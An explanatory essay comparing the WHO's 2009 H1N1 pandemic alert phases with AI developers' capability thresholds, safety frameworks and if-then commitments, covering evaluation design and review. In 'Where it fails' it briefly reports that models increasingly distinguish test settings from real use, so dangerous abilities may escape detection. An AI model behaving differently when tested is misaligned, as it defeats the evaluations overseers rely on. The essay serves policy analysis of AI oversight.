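# Designing AI capability thresholds: lessons from the WHO's pandemic alert phases

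## What alert phases and capability thresholds are

A pandemic alert phase and an AI capability threshold are both triggers, meaning stated conditions that are supposed to set off a stated action once someone judges them to be met. The World Health Organization (WHO) had six numbered alert phases for influenza, and in June 2009 it declared the highest one over a new H1N1 virus that caused only mild illness in most patients. Critics accused it of working from rigid definitions, overreacting, and taking advice from people with ties to vaccine makers. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have been writing their own triggers. When a model reaches a defined level of dangerous ability, the developer is supposed to put particular safeguards in place or hold the model back.

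The WHO's influenza phases are useful to anyone designing AI thresholds because the WHO drafted them, revised them, used them in a real emergency and then ended the alert. An outside panel led by Harvey Fineberg, the Review Committee, examined the episode and reported in 2011. AI thresholds have no comparable record. The developer Anthropic introduced the first policy built on them in September 2023 and has already rewritten it substantially.

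### The four parts of a trigger

Disputes about triggers often confuse faults that need different remedies, so it helps to divide a trigger into four parts. The *condition* is what must be true for the trigger to be met, such as a virus spreading in two regions or a model being able to coach a novice in making a weapon. The *measurement* is how people find out whether the condition holds, using case reports and laboratory samples in public health and test results in AI. The *decision* is when whoever has the authority declares the condition met. The *response* is what the declaration sets off. A trigger with a precisely worded condition can still fail because no available test can settle whether it holds, and a good test changes little if the person reading the result has strong reasons to delay the decision.

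### The WHO's regulations and its two alarms

The WHO is the United Nations agency for health. It collects reports of disease, issues guidance and coordinates help between countries, but it cannot close a border or buy a population's vaccines. Governments decide whether to do those things. The WHO works through six regional offices, and their regions mattered in 2009 because the highest alert phases depended partly on how many regions a virus had reached.

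The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the treaty under which countries report outbreaks to the WHO. The 2005 revision, which followed the SARS epidemic, gives governments four questions to ask about an event: is its impact on public health serious, is it unusual or unexpected, is there a significant risk of international spread, and is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. This rule has all four parts of a trigger: the condition is two yes answers, national disease surveillance provides the measurement, the government decides, and the response is the notification. Governments must always report a human case of a new influenza subtype, regardless of the answers to these questions.

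A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is the formal alarm under the same treaty. The WHO's Director-General declares one after hearing from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through international spread, and be one that may need a coordinated response. The WHO has made nine declarations since 2005, from the 2009 influenza pandemic to the 2026 Ebola epidemic in Ituri province in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Each declaration comes with temporary recommendations, which the WHO must review every three months.

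The influenza phases were a separate system, set out in the WHO's pandemic planning guidance rather than in the treaty. They ran from phase 1, with no known human infections from animal influenza viruses, to phase 6, with community outbreaks in more than one WHO region. The WHO could declare a PHEIC and raise the influenza phase at different times. In late April 2009, it declared a PHEIC over H1N1 while the phase was still at 3.

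### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Lawmakers need a measurable way to identify these models, so California's frontier AI law uses computing power. It covers models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. Size alone does not make a model dangerous, so a capability threshold is based on what the model can do. It is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires particular safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, one threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious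 potential for catastrophe.

The promise attached to a threshold is an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Part of its appeal is political. People who think a dangerous capability is imminent can expect the commitment to produce safeguards soon, while people who think it will never arrive are agreeing to little more than a programme of testing.

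Karnofsky's worked example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The condition, which he calls a tripwire, is that the model can coach a malicious person to a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If a model meets this condition, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help from it, and must store its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it. Karnofsky notes that in practice this probably means pausing development once there are warning signs.

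Measurement is the hard part of the example. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has an ability of this kind. The ideal evaluation would give novices the model, give a control group only textbooks and a search engine, and see who succeeds in making and releasing a weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Karnofsky describes a series of substitutes, each easier to run than the last but less like the ideal experiment. Researchers can give participants laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that use a harmless stand-in. They can have a human expert act as a future model, learn from the transcripts where novices get stuck, and turn those points into automated questions. Or they can quiz the model on chemistry and biology, which was the usual practice when he wrote.

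A poor score on an easy quiz is reassuring because a model that fails it is unlikely to manage the real task, but the score can mislead if the testers did not know how to get the best out of the model. A good score is much weaker evidence that the model can manage the task, since it may have memorised similar questions. Karnofsky's remedy is for the developer to leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has reached it.

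Karnofsky said least about the decision. Company policies at the time left the judgement to the company, with some provision for informing the board and commissioning outside audits. He expected the scheme to depend in the long run on qualified auditors and regulation. He also allowed for an escape clause, under which a developer could drop its commitments if a rival with no such commitments was close to building something more capable.

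Karnofsky is among those who have since questioned how firm these promises should be. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled that one original aim was to make developers work urgently on safeguards, and that this never needed ironclad commitments, only some embarrassment at falling short. When Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, he argued for the change. Zvi Mowshowitz, who criticizes the revision in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes him as now regarding specific commitments as a mistake and preferring aspirational goals. Anthropic's current policy still lists capability thresholds, but for each one it separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic declines to promise to follow unilaterally.

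### Who has thresholds, and who asks for them

A developer usually sets out its thresholds, tests and safeguards in one public document, called its safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. In December 2025, nine of the frameworks contained capability thresholds, all but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Eight gave conditions for halting development.

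By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller versions of their safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute judged that these had "weak teeth" because some lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect that month, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an earlier assessment of twelve frameworks, found the commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. A company that adopted every best practice found among its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

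The broadest call for thresholds is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more have since joined. The signatories promised to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless they reduce it. In the extreme case, they promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risk they cannot bring below that level. The commitments are voluntary. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes an undated list of signatories that had not yet published a framework, among them Mistral AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI.

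The European Union's AI Act comes with a Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Developers who sign it commit to defining tiers of systemic risk by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached.

California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law lets the developers choose the thresholds. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the reasoning: companies design the practices because they hold most of the technical expertise, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws that cover safety frameworks and incident reports (American Enterprise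 Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

California may take some of that choice away from developers. The state would set baseline standards itself and could order a model shut down in an emergency under the November recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). These recommendations are proposals, as is the federal FRONTIER Act. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported the bill's updated text the same month.

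The WHO had one set of phases for every country, but AI has many sets of thresholds, and they are not equivalent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording for cyberattacks at the three leading developers. OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect, so the same model could cross OpenAI's "High" level without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026. Many of the tests are internal to the companies, which makes it hard for anyone else to confirm that a model has crossed a threshold.

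### Where the comparison holds

Alert phases and capability thresholds are most alike in the quality of the evidence behind them. When the WHO declared its emergency in April 2009, H1N1 had been found in three countries and nobody yet knew how deadly it was. AI developers face similar uncertainty about biological weapons. Anthropic (2026), explaining its February revision, described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic responded with precautionary activation, which means applying a level's safeguards because the developer cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the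 second *International AI Safety Report*, found that several companies had done the same in 2025. They call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed.

Outside review reduces the uncertainty but does not always remove it. METR reviewers with access to private data agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low. However, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they judged it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

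In both fields, the burden of acting can discourage people from declaring that action is needed. A country that reports an outbreak risks losing trade and travellers, so it has a reason to report late. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, part of the case for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare the higher thresholds reached, because doing so would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. Developers do sometimes accept such burdens. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

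The announcement itself also has effects, whatever measures follow. The WHO's website drew almost two million visits in three hours on 26 April 2009, and some critics argued that declaring an emergency over an outbreak in three countries fed public fear. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act as well, but it conceded in 2026 that this had mostly not happened. A developer is less able to persuade others when it is unsure whether it has crossed its own threshold.

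### Where it fails

An AI developer trains the model, often designs and runs the tests, and earns money from the release, whereas the WHO did not make the H1N1 virus. The developer's nearest counterpart in public health is a government reporting its own outbreak, though even that government did not set out to produce one. But because a developer makes its models, it can decline to build the next one, an option the WHO never had with a virus. Testing a model also differs from testing a virus in a laboratory sample, which cannot detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous ability may go undetected before release.

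AI thresholds also differ from the influenza phases in timing. The lower phases were for preparation, but the upper ones recorded spread that had already happened and that laboratories could confirm. Developers mean their thresholds to take effect before any harm. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind these thresholds as tripwires rather than forecasts, because the commitment sets who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. In practice, a threshold can also depend on a forecast. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if the company can "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation. On 10 November 2026, in a securities filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic declared this threshold met because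 of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. The WHO's 2009 phases had no provision for declaring phase 6 on the basis of expected spread.

An early trigger also depends on someone predicting the danger correctly. Mengesha and colleagues point out that influenza pandemics topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that the resulting plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments have the same weakness, since the risks that matter most may be ones nobody wrote a threshold for.

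Finally, epidemics recede as infection and vaccination build up immunity, and the WHO can then lower the alert, as it did in August 2010. AI capabilities that have spread do not recede in this way. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards. Anterola and colleagues account for this in their estimates of harm with a multiplier for the form of release. The multiplier is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's own servers, below 1 where the developer restricts access, and can be above 1 for open weights. A developer that keeps the weights to itself can still withdraw a model or limit it to vetted users, but that affects only its own copy. Karnofsky expects any given set of capabilities to become cheaper and easier to produce over time, which brings in developers who have made no commitments.

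## The WHO phase system and its use in 2009

The WHO introduced its influenza phases in 1999, in its first global plan for a pandemic, two years after doctors in Hong Kong detected the first human cases of H5N1 avian influenza. The WHO would raise the phase as a new virus came closer to causing a pandemic, so that governments could step up their preparations gradually and without alarming the public. Margaret Chan, the Director-General in 2009, conceded to the Review Committee in September 2010 that the phases had "the opposite effect". She said they dramatized each step towards a declaration and made people more anxious, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO pandemic review group concludes third session*.

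### Plans built around bird flu

H5N1 dominated the next decade of planning. The Review Committee explains why in its report, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (WHO, 2011). About 60 percent of people with confirmed H5N1 infections died. That figure excludes undetected infections, so the true risk of death may have been lower, but it was still far above that of any known pandemic strain. The 1918 virus killed an estimated 2 to 3 percent of the people it made ill. But H5N1 seldom passed from birds to people, and even less often between people. Planners could assume that an H5N1 pandemic would kill very large numbers of people, and they also had some hope of stopping one at its source.

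In late 2005 the WHO began to develop that hope into a strategy called rapid containment. Health workers would find the first cluster of cases, hand out antiviral drugs across the affected area, and block transmission with isolation, quarantine and border controls. The response to the SARS epidemic had shown that a large international operation could change the course of a disease, and two mathematical models published in 2005 suggested that the approach could work for influenza if it began fast enough. The WHO estimated that it would have to begin within three weeks at most. The WHO stockpiled three million donated courses of the antiviral oseltamivir, and some countries rehearsed the operation.

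H1N1 was milder and harder to contain than expected. The great majority of patients did not need hospital treatment, and the virus reached several countries within days, so containment was never really feasible. The phases did not measure severity, an omission that mattered much more for H1N1 than it would have for a virus as lethal as H5N1.

The WHO revised its plan in 2005 and again in 2009. The second revision took 17 months and drew more than 600 public comments. By then many countries had built their own plans on the six phases, so the WHO kept six phases but rewrote their conditions, aiming to base them on observable events. It posted the new guidance on its website on 25 April 2009, the same day the Emergency Committee first met to discuss H1N1.

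### The six phases

The 2009 guidance gave each phase a condition and a rough estimate of how likely a pandemic was.

| Phase | Condition | Estimated probability of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No influenza virus circulating in animals is known to have infected people | Uncertain |
| 2 | An influenza virus circulating in wild or domesticated animals has infected people, which makes it a potential pandemic threat | Uncertain |
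| 3 | An animal virus, or a virus with a mixture of animal and human influenza genes, has caused sporadic cases or small clusters in people, but does not spread between them well enough to sustain community-level outbreaks | Uncertain |
| 4 | Verified human-to-human transmission of such a virus, at a level able to sustain community-level outbreaks | Medium to high |
| 5 | Sustained community-level outbreaks of the same virus in two or more countries of one WHO region | High to certain |
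| 6 | The Phase 5 condition, plus sustained community-level outbreaks of the same virus in at least one country of another WHO region | Pandemic in progress |

The step from Phase 3 to Phase 4 depends on whether the virus can keep spreading through a community. A few infections between people are not enough, so the phase can stay at 3 if someone catches the virus while nursing a sick relative without protection. Phases 5 and 6 depend on how many countries and regions have had the kind of outbreak that Phase 4 describes. The conditions for Phases 4, 5 and 6 don't specify how many cases or weeks would make an outbreak "sustained".

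Each virus had its own phase, and H5N1 stayed at Phase 3 throughout 2009 while H1N1 moved to higher phases. The WHO could skip phases or go back. It could go straight from Phase 3 to Phase 5 or 6 if a mild virus spread widely before anyone noticed it, and return from Phase 4 to Phase 3 if containment worked. After Phase 6, the system had a post-peak period, a provision for a new wave, and a post-pandemic period, when influenza had returned to its usual seasonal level.

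### An emergency at Phase 3

The first cases occurred in Mexico in February and early March 2009. They looked like the end of the normal influenza season, though there was more illness than the year before. By 6 April, health officials had counted 444 cases in La Gloria, a pig-farming community of about 2,600 people in Veracruz state. The WHO's regional office for the Americas saw local media reports and asked Mexico about them on 12 April. Mexico confirmed the outbreak. It had applied the treaty's four questions and told the WHO that the event might be an international emergency.

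Meanwhile, two children in neighbouring counties of southern California had fallen ill at the end of March. Both recovered. Local laboratories could not identify the virus, but in mid-April the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that it was a new influenza A virus, probably from pigs. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States found that patients in Mexico had the same virus as the children.

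By 24 April, the United States had seven confirmed cases, five in California and two in Texas. Mexico had nearly 1,000 cases, including 59 deaths, but laboratories had confirmed few of them. The American cases alone fitted Phase 3, since they were sporadic. The Mexican figures suggested a much larger outbreak, if the new virus was responsible. The WHO opened its emergency operations centre in Geneva early that morning. Chan, who was on her way to New York, went straight to the regional office in Washington. After a conference call that day, she and officials from the WHO and Mexico agreed that they were probably dealing with a PHEIC.

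On 25 April, the Emergency Committee agreed, and Chan declared the emergency. The committee advised her to stay at Phase 3. Many public health officials had expected a move to Phase 4, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO declares public health emergency as US swine flu cases rise* (2009), but Chan said the WHO might need a few more days to gather evidence. For example, she wanted to know how many of some 800 severe illnesses in Mexico City were due to the new virus.

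The two decisions were consistent because their triggers required different levels of proof. An event can be a PHEIC because of what it may lead to, so a new virus in two countries, with dozens of unexplained deaths in one of them, qualified even though the facts were unclear. Phase 4 required someone to have verified that the virus could sustain outbreaks in a community, and nobody could do that yet without laboratory results for most of the Mexican patients.

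### From Phase 3 to Phase 5 in two days

On 26 April, with the alert still at phase 3, Keiji Fukuda, the WHO's assistant director-general responsible for health security, told reporters that the Emergency Committee would meet again on Tuesday unless new information required an earlier meeting (CIDRAP News, *WHO holding at pandemic alert phase 3 for now*, 2009). The committee met a day earlier than planned, on Monday, 27 April.

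By then the virus had spread further within Mexico and the United States, and laboratories had confirmed cases in Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom. The committee reviewed the confirmed outbreaks in the three North American countries and reports of possible spread elsewhere (Chan, *Statement by WHO Director-General, Dr Margaret Chan*, 2009). Its members thought the evidence incomplete but agreed on Phase 4. They judged that the virus met the criterion of being able to cause sustained outbreaks in a community (CIDRAP News, *WHO raises pandemic alert to phase 4*, 2009). Fukuda said that this made a pandemic more likely but not inevitable, and Chan left open a return to Phase 3.

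Phase 4 was meant to trigger rapid containment. On the day the WHO declared it, however, the committee advised that the virus had already spread too far to contain and that countries should focus on limiting the harm. The condition for Phase 4 had been written for a virus detected near its source. By the time the WHO could verify that H1N1 met the condition, containment, the main response tied to it, could no longer work.

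Two days later, nine countries had reported 148 confirmed cases. WHO's *Description of the situation* (2009) gives the breakdown for the evening of 29 April: 91 in the United States, 26 in Mexico, 13 in Canada, five in the United Kingdom, four in Spain, three each in Germany and New Zealand, two in Israel and one in Austria. Seven of the Mexican patients and one of the American patients had died. Mexico had far fewer confirmed cases than the United States, although it had reported nearly 1,000 suspected cases five days earlier. The count reflected the laboratories' progress in confirming cases, not the spread of the virus.

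Chan raised the alert to Phase 5 that evening. When reporters asked how the criterion had been met, she said the WHO had "definitely" seen sustained human-to-human transmission and community spread in Mexico and was now seeing it in the United States, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO raises pandemic alert to phase 5* (2009). Of the 91 American cases, 51 were in New York City. Mexico and the United States belong to the same WHO region, so two countries in one region now had community outbreaks. The cases in Europe, Israel and New Zealand did not raise the alert to Phase 6 because they showed that the virus had reached other regions, often with a returning traveller, but not that it was spreading through communities there.

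The guidance worded the Phase 5 condition in two ways, which leaves some doubt about when it was met. The table of phases required sustained community-level outbreaks in two countries, and Chan used this version in public. The explanatory text required only human-to-human spread into at least two countries of one region. The Review Committee reports that when Chan spoke to three officers of the Emergency Committee on 29 April, they agreed that Phase 5 had "technically already been reached", because the virus was spreading between people in two countries. On that looser reading, the WHO could arguably have declared Phase 5 on 27 April, when it declared Phase 4. The difference was only two days here, but if an AI developer's framework words a threshold in two ways, a model could cross one version and not the other.

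### Six weeks at Phase 5

The WHO then stayed at Phase 5 for six weeks. In May, most of the known illness outside Mexico was mild, and Chan told the annual meeting of member states that nobody could say whether this was "just the calm before the storm". By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 laboratory-confirmed cases. The virus was still infecting people in the northern hemisphere, and infections were increasing in South America and Australia as the southern winter began.

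The criterion for Phase 6 was a sustained community-level outbreak in a second WHO region, and neither number showed whether that had happened. In principle, 73 countries could each have had a handful of infected travellers and no outbreak of their own. Officials needed to know whether people outside the Americas were catching the virus from sources that nobody could trace. On 9 June, Fukuda tried to prepare journalists for the announcement of Phase 6. He said it would mean that the virus had become established in at least two regions, and would not mean that people were becoming more seriously ill.

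On 11 June, the Emergency Committee unanimously advised the change and Chan announced a pandemic. There were 28,774 confirmed cases in 74 countries that day, only one more country than two days earlier. CIDRAP News' *WHO declares pandemic of novel H1N1 virus* (2009) reported growing signs of community transmission in Chile (1,694 cases), Australia (1,307) and the United Kingdom (822). Chile had the most cases of the three, but only Australia or the United Kingdom could satisfy the Phase 6 criterion, because both are outside the WHO region that Chile shares with Mexico and the United States. Chan said that health officials in several countries could no longer trace the spread to "clearly defined chains" of transmission.

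The move to Phase 6 came late by the WHO's own rule. CIDRAP News reported that the WHO had delayed for weeks because it feared trade embargoes, travel restrictions and hospitals full of worried but healthy people. Michael Osterholm, who directed the centre that publishes CIDRAP News, welcomed the declaration because it brought the official phase back into line with countries' surveillance data. Critics later accused the WHO of rushing to Phase 6 for the benefit of vaccine makers. The Review Committee answered that the WHO had instead waited until community spread in several regions was undeniable. Whatever freedom the rules gave Chan to wait, the evidence from Australia and the United Kingdom makes it hard to argue that the criterion was not met on 11 June.

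Chan called the pandemic "moderate" in the same announcement. The WHO had promised to describe its severity when declaring Phase 6, to prevent overreaction, but it published no severity scale and did not define "moderate". When reporters asked what the word meant, Fukuda said that most patients had mild illness, some younger people had become severely ill or died, and health systems were under stress but generally coping.

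### How many people died

By August 2010, when the WHO declared the pandemic over, countries had recorded about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths. This count is a minimum because many people died without being tested, especially where laboratories were scarce, and a patient can die of a complication after the virus has become undetectable. Estimates of the number of people who fell ill ranged from several tens of millions to 200 million.

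Later researchers tried to estimate the deaths that laboratories missed. *Estimated global mortality associated with the first 12 months of 2009 pandemic influenza A H1N1 virus circulation* (Dawood, Iuliano and colleagues, 2012) combined data on how many people fell ill in a dozen countries with estimates of how likely a patient was to die. It estimated about 201,200 deaths from respiratory disease, with a range of 105,700 to 395,600, and another 83,300 from heart disease and strokes, together about fifteen times the confirmed count. *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* (Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2013) instead used death records to find deaths above the expected number, and estimated 123,000 to 203,000 respiratory deaths in the last nine months of 2009. The two methods roughly agree, so it is reasonable to think that the pandemic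 killed between 100,000 and 400,000 people through respiratory illness.

By these estimates, the pandemic killed about as many people as a normal influenza year, or somewhat fewer. The WHO puts the annual toll of seasonal influenza at 250,000 to 500,000 deaths. That figure is an estimate of all deaths, so comparing it with the 18,500 laboratory-confirmed pandemic deaths wrongly makes the pandemic look trivial. The pandemic was still far less deadly than those of 1957 and 1968, which killed an estimated one to four million people each, or that of 1918, which killed 20 to 50 million.

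The dead were also much younger than in a normal year. In the United States, 87 percent of them were under 65. Compared with typical seasonal influenza, the risk of death was seven times as high for children and twelve times as high for working-age adults. Earlier exposure to related viruses may have given older people some protection. A death at 25 and a death at 85 count equally in a death toll, so the toll understates the pandemic's harm relative to seasonal influenza.

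### The Review Committee

Chan proposed an outside review in January 2010, amid accusations of exaggeration and commercial influence, and the WHO's Executive Board agreed. The committee began work on 12 April, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO's Chan Responds to Allegations of Misconduct on Flu Pandemic* (2010), four months before the pandemic officially ended. Its tasks were to assess how the IHR had functioned since they came into force in 2007, to assess the global response to H1N1, including the WHO's part in it, and to draw lessons for future emergencies. It did not examine how individual countries had performed or whether the response had been worth its cost, so its report cannot be used to judge whether governments bought too much vaccine.

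Harvey Fineberg and the other members heard witnesses in Geneva, in sessions open to governments and the media. The witnesses included prominent critics such as Fiona Godlee, the editor of the *British Medical Journal*, and Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament who represented his country at the Council of Europe. The committee also questioned vaccine and drug manufacturers, health officials from many countries, and WHO staff. It had unrestricted access to internal WHO documents, though members had to sign non-disclosure agreements to read confidential legal papers. The committee deliberated in private, released draft conclusions for comment in March 2011, and published its final report that spring.

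This gave the committee far better evidence than any outside critic had, but the committee was not fully separate from the organisation it was judging. The WHO had set it up under its own treaty and supplied its briefing notes. Several members worked for WHO member governments, including Norway's state epidemiologist and the head of disease control at Indonesia's health ministry (WHO, *IHR Review Committee Members*, 2011). John Mackenzie, one of the original members, chaired the Emergency Committee that had advised Chan in 2009. He resigned before the review finished and appeared as a witness. AI has a similar problem when a developer chooses its own reviewers and controls what they may see.

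The first of the committee's three summary conclusions was that the IHR had made the world better prepared for emergencies, but that many countries could not yet detect and report outbreaks as the treaty requires and were not on course to do so by the 2012 deadline. Of the 194 countries bound by the treaty, 128 had answered a WHO questionnaire on their progress. Only 58 percent of those had a national plan for meeting the requirements, and 10 percent said they had fully met them. The phases depended on this surveillance because the WHO could not verify a community outbreak in a country that could not detect one.

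The committee's second conclusion was that the WHO had "performed well in many ways", had faced difficulties built into the system, and had shown some shortcomings. The committee found "no evidence of malfeasance". It praised the speed of the early response, including the first candidate vaccine viruses within 32 days of the PHEIC declaration and more than three million courses of antiviral drugs for 72 countries. The faults it listed included the lack of a consistent measure of severity, a "needlessly complex" phase structure, and poor handling of advisers' possible conflicts of interest.

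The Review Committee held that critics who accused the WHO of exaggeration could fairly judge it only on what people knew at the time. As late as August 2009, scientific advisers to the American president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States, and the middle and upper figures turned out to be about five times too high. By that August, countries that wanted vaccine had already had to order it.

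The third conclusion was that the world was "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic" or any similar emergency. Most people survived H1N1, the virus that had tested the alert system, without treatment, but vaccine still reached many poorer countries late or not at all. Fineberg wrote in his preface that the world had been lucky.

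## Severity and spread: what the trigger measures

The top phases of the WHO's alert scale measured only spread, so the WHO could declare its highest alert and call the pandemic "moderate" on the same day. For the same reason, H1N1, which most patients recovered from at home, reached Phase 6 in seven weeks while the far deadlier H5N1 stayed at Phase 3.

### Why the WHO rejected a severity index

The WHO had also considered measuring severity. In April 2008, while drafting the new guidance, it held a consultation at which experts discussed a global severity index. The United States already had its own Pandemic Severity Index, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) introduced in 2007. It had five categories, based mainly on the case fatality ratio (deaths divided by cases). A pandemic with a ratio below 0.1 percent was in Category 1, and one with a ratio of 2 percent or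 more was in Category 5.

The Review Committee's report to the WHO sets out the experts' objections. The same virus would do more harm in a country with weak hospitals or a less healthy population, so figures from the first countries affected might mislead the others. Early data would be sparse, and countries would miss some cases and misclassify others. Severity could also change during the pandemic. The WHO decided that these differences between countries made a pre-set index impossible to use. At a second consultation, in May 2008, experts added that a numerical scale might imply precision that nobody could achieve.

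In its 2009 guidance, WHO therefore promised to rate severity as mild, intermediate or severe. It listed signs to look for, such as the case fatality ratio and unexpected patterns of death, but gave no cut-offs. On 28 April, three days after the guidance appeared, WHO staff concluded that they had too little data to rate H1N1 globally. In a teleconference the next day, Mexico described a severe and fast-spreading disease, while Canada and the United States described sporadic mild cases.

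At regional meetings on 1 June, participants objected to the word "mild" and discussed an alternative scale of moderate, aggravated and severe. Ten days later, the Emergency Committee settled on "moderate". That word was closest to the middle rating on the guidance's scale but was the lowest rating on the alternative scale, so an outsider could not tell which rating the committee meant.

The Review Committee accepted that severity is hard to measure, but it thought the lack of a "consistent, measurable and understandable depiction" of it had caused problems. The WHO had used "mild" and "moderate" without defining them, sometimes to describe one patient's illness and sometimes to describe the whole pandemic. These can differ because a virus that is mild in most patients can still kill many people if it infects enough of them.

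Even so, the committee wanted the definition of a pandemic to depend only on spread. It recommended that countries measure the severity of every influenza epidemic, including seasonal ones, and use the results to decide how to respond. This would give officials practice and a baseline for comparison. Critics separately complained that the WHO had dropped severity from an earlier definition, but the case for leaving it out is the same whether or not they were right. Laboratories can confirm that a virus is spreading well before anyone knows how deadly it is, so a trigger that required both facts would be delayed until severity was known.

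### A fatality ratio from the first week

An early index based on Mexico's figures might have put the outbreak far into Category 5. As of 24 April 2009, Mexico had counted 59 deaths among nearly 1,000 cases, most of them unconfirmed. That is a fatality rate of 5.9 percent, about twice the estimate for 1918. Rates among confirmed cases were even less consistent. By 29 April, seven of Mexico's 26 confirmed patients had died (27 percent), compared with one of 91 in the United States (1.1 percent).

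Later estimates were much lower. *Pandemic Potential of a Strain of Influenza A (H1N1)* (Fraser, Donnelly and colleagues, 2009) estimated that about 23,000 people in Mexico had been infected by late April, with a fatality ratio of 0.4 percent and a range of 0.3 to 1.8 percent. *The Severity of Pandemic H1N1 Influenza in the United States, from April to July 2009* (Presanis, De Angelis and colleagues, 2009) estimated that about 0.05 percent of Americans with symptoms died, and one of its methods gave an even lower figure. A ratio of 0.05 percent falls in Category 1 and is less than a hundredth of the crude Mexican ratio.

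Missed mild cases explain much of the difference. Most people with a fever and a cough stay at home and are never counted, while people who die in hospital usually are. If Mexico had recorded only one in every 50 people who were ill, there would have been 50,000 cases, and 59 deaths would be a fatality rate of 0.12 percent.

The delay between illness and death biases the ratio in the opposite direction. In a growing outbreak, most of the people counted fell ill recently, and some of them will die later. Suppose cases double every week and patients who die do so two weeks after falling ill. The deaths so far would then have come from an outbreak a quarter of the present size. Deaths among everyone already ill would eventually reach four times the current number, or 236, which is 0.47 percent of 50,000 cases.

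In this example, the missed cases make the crude ratio 50 times too high and the delay makes it four times too low, so overall it is about twelve times too high. Both factors are assumptions chosen for the arithmetic. In April 2009 nobody knew their true values, or how many of the 59 people had died of something else.

Collecting more of the same data might not have helped. Some countries tested mainly patients who were severely ill or at high risk, which made the virus look deadlier than it was. Others tested every suspected case until they ran out of supplies and could no longer test hospital patients. In July 2009 the WHO stopped requiring countries to test and report individual cases. The Review Committee thought that rates of hospital admission, complications and death in the first countries affected would have been more useful than continued case counts.

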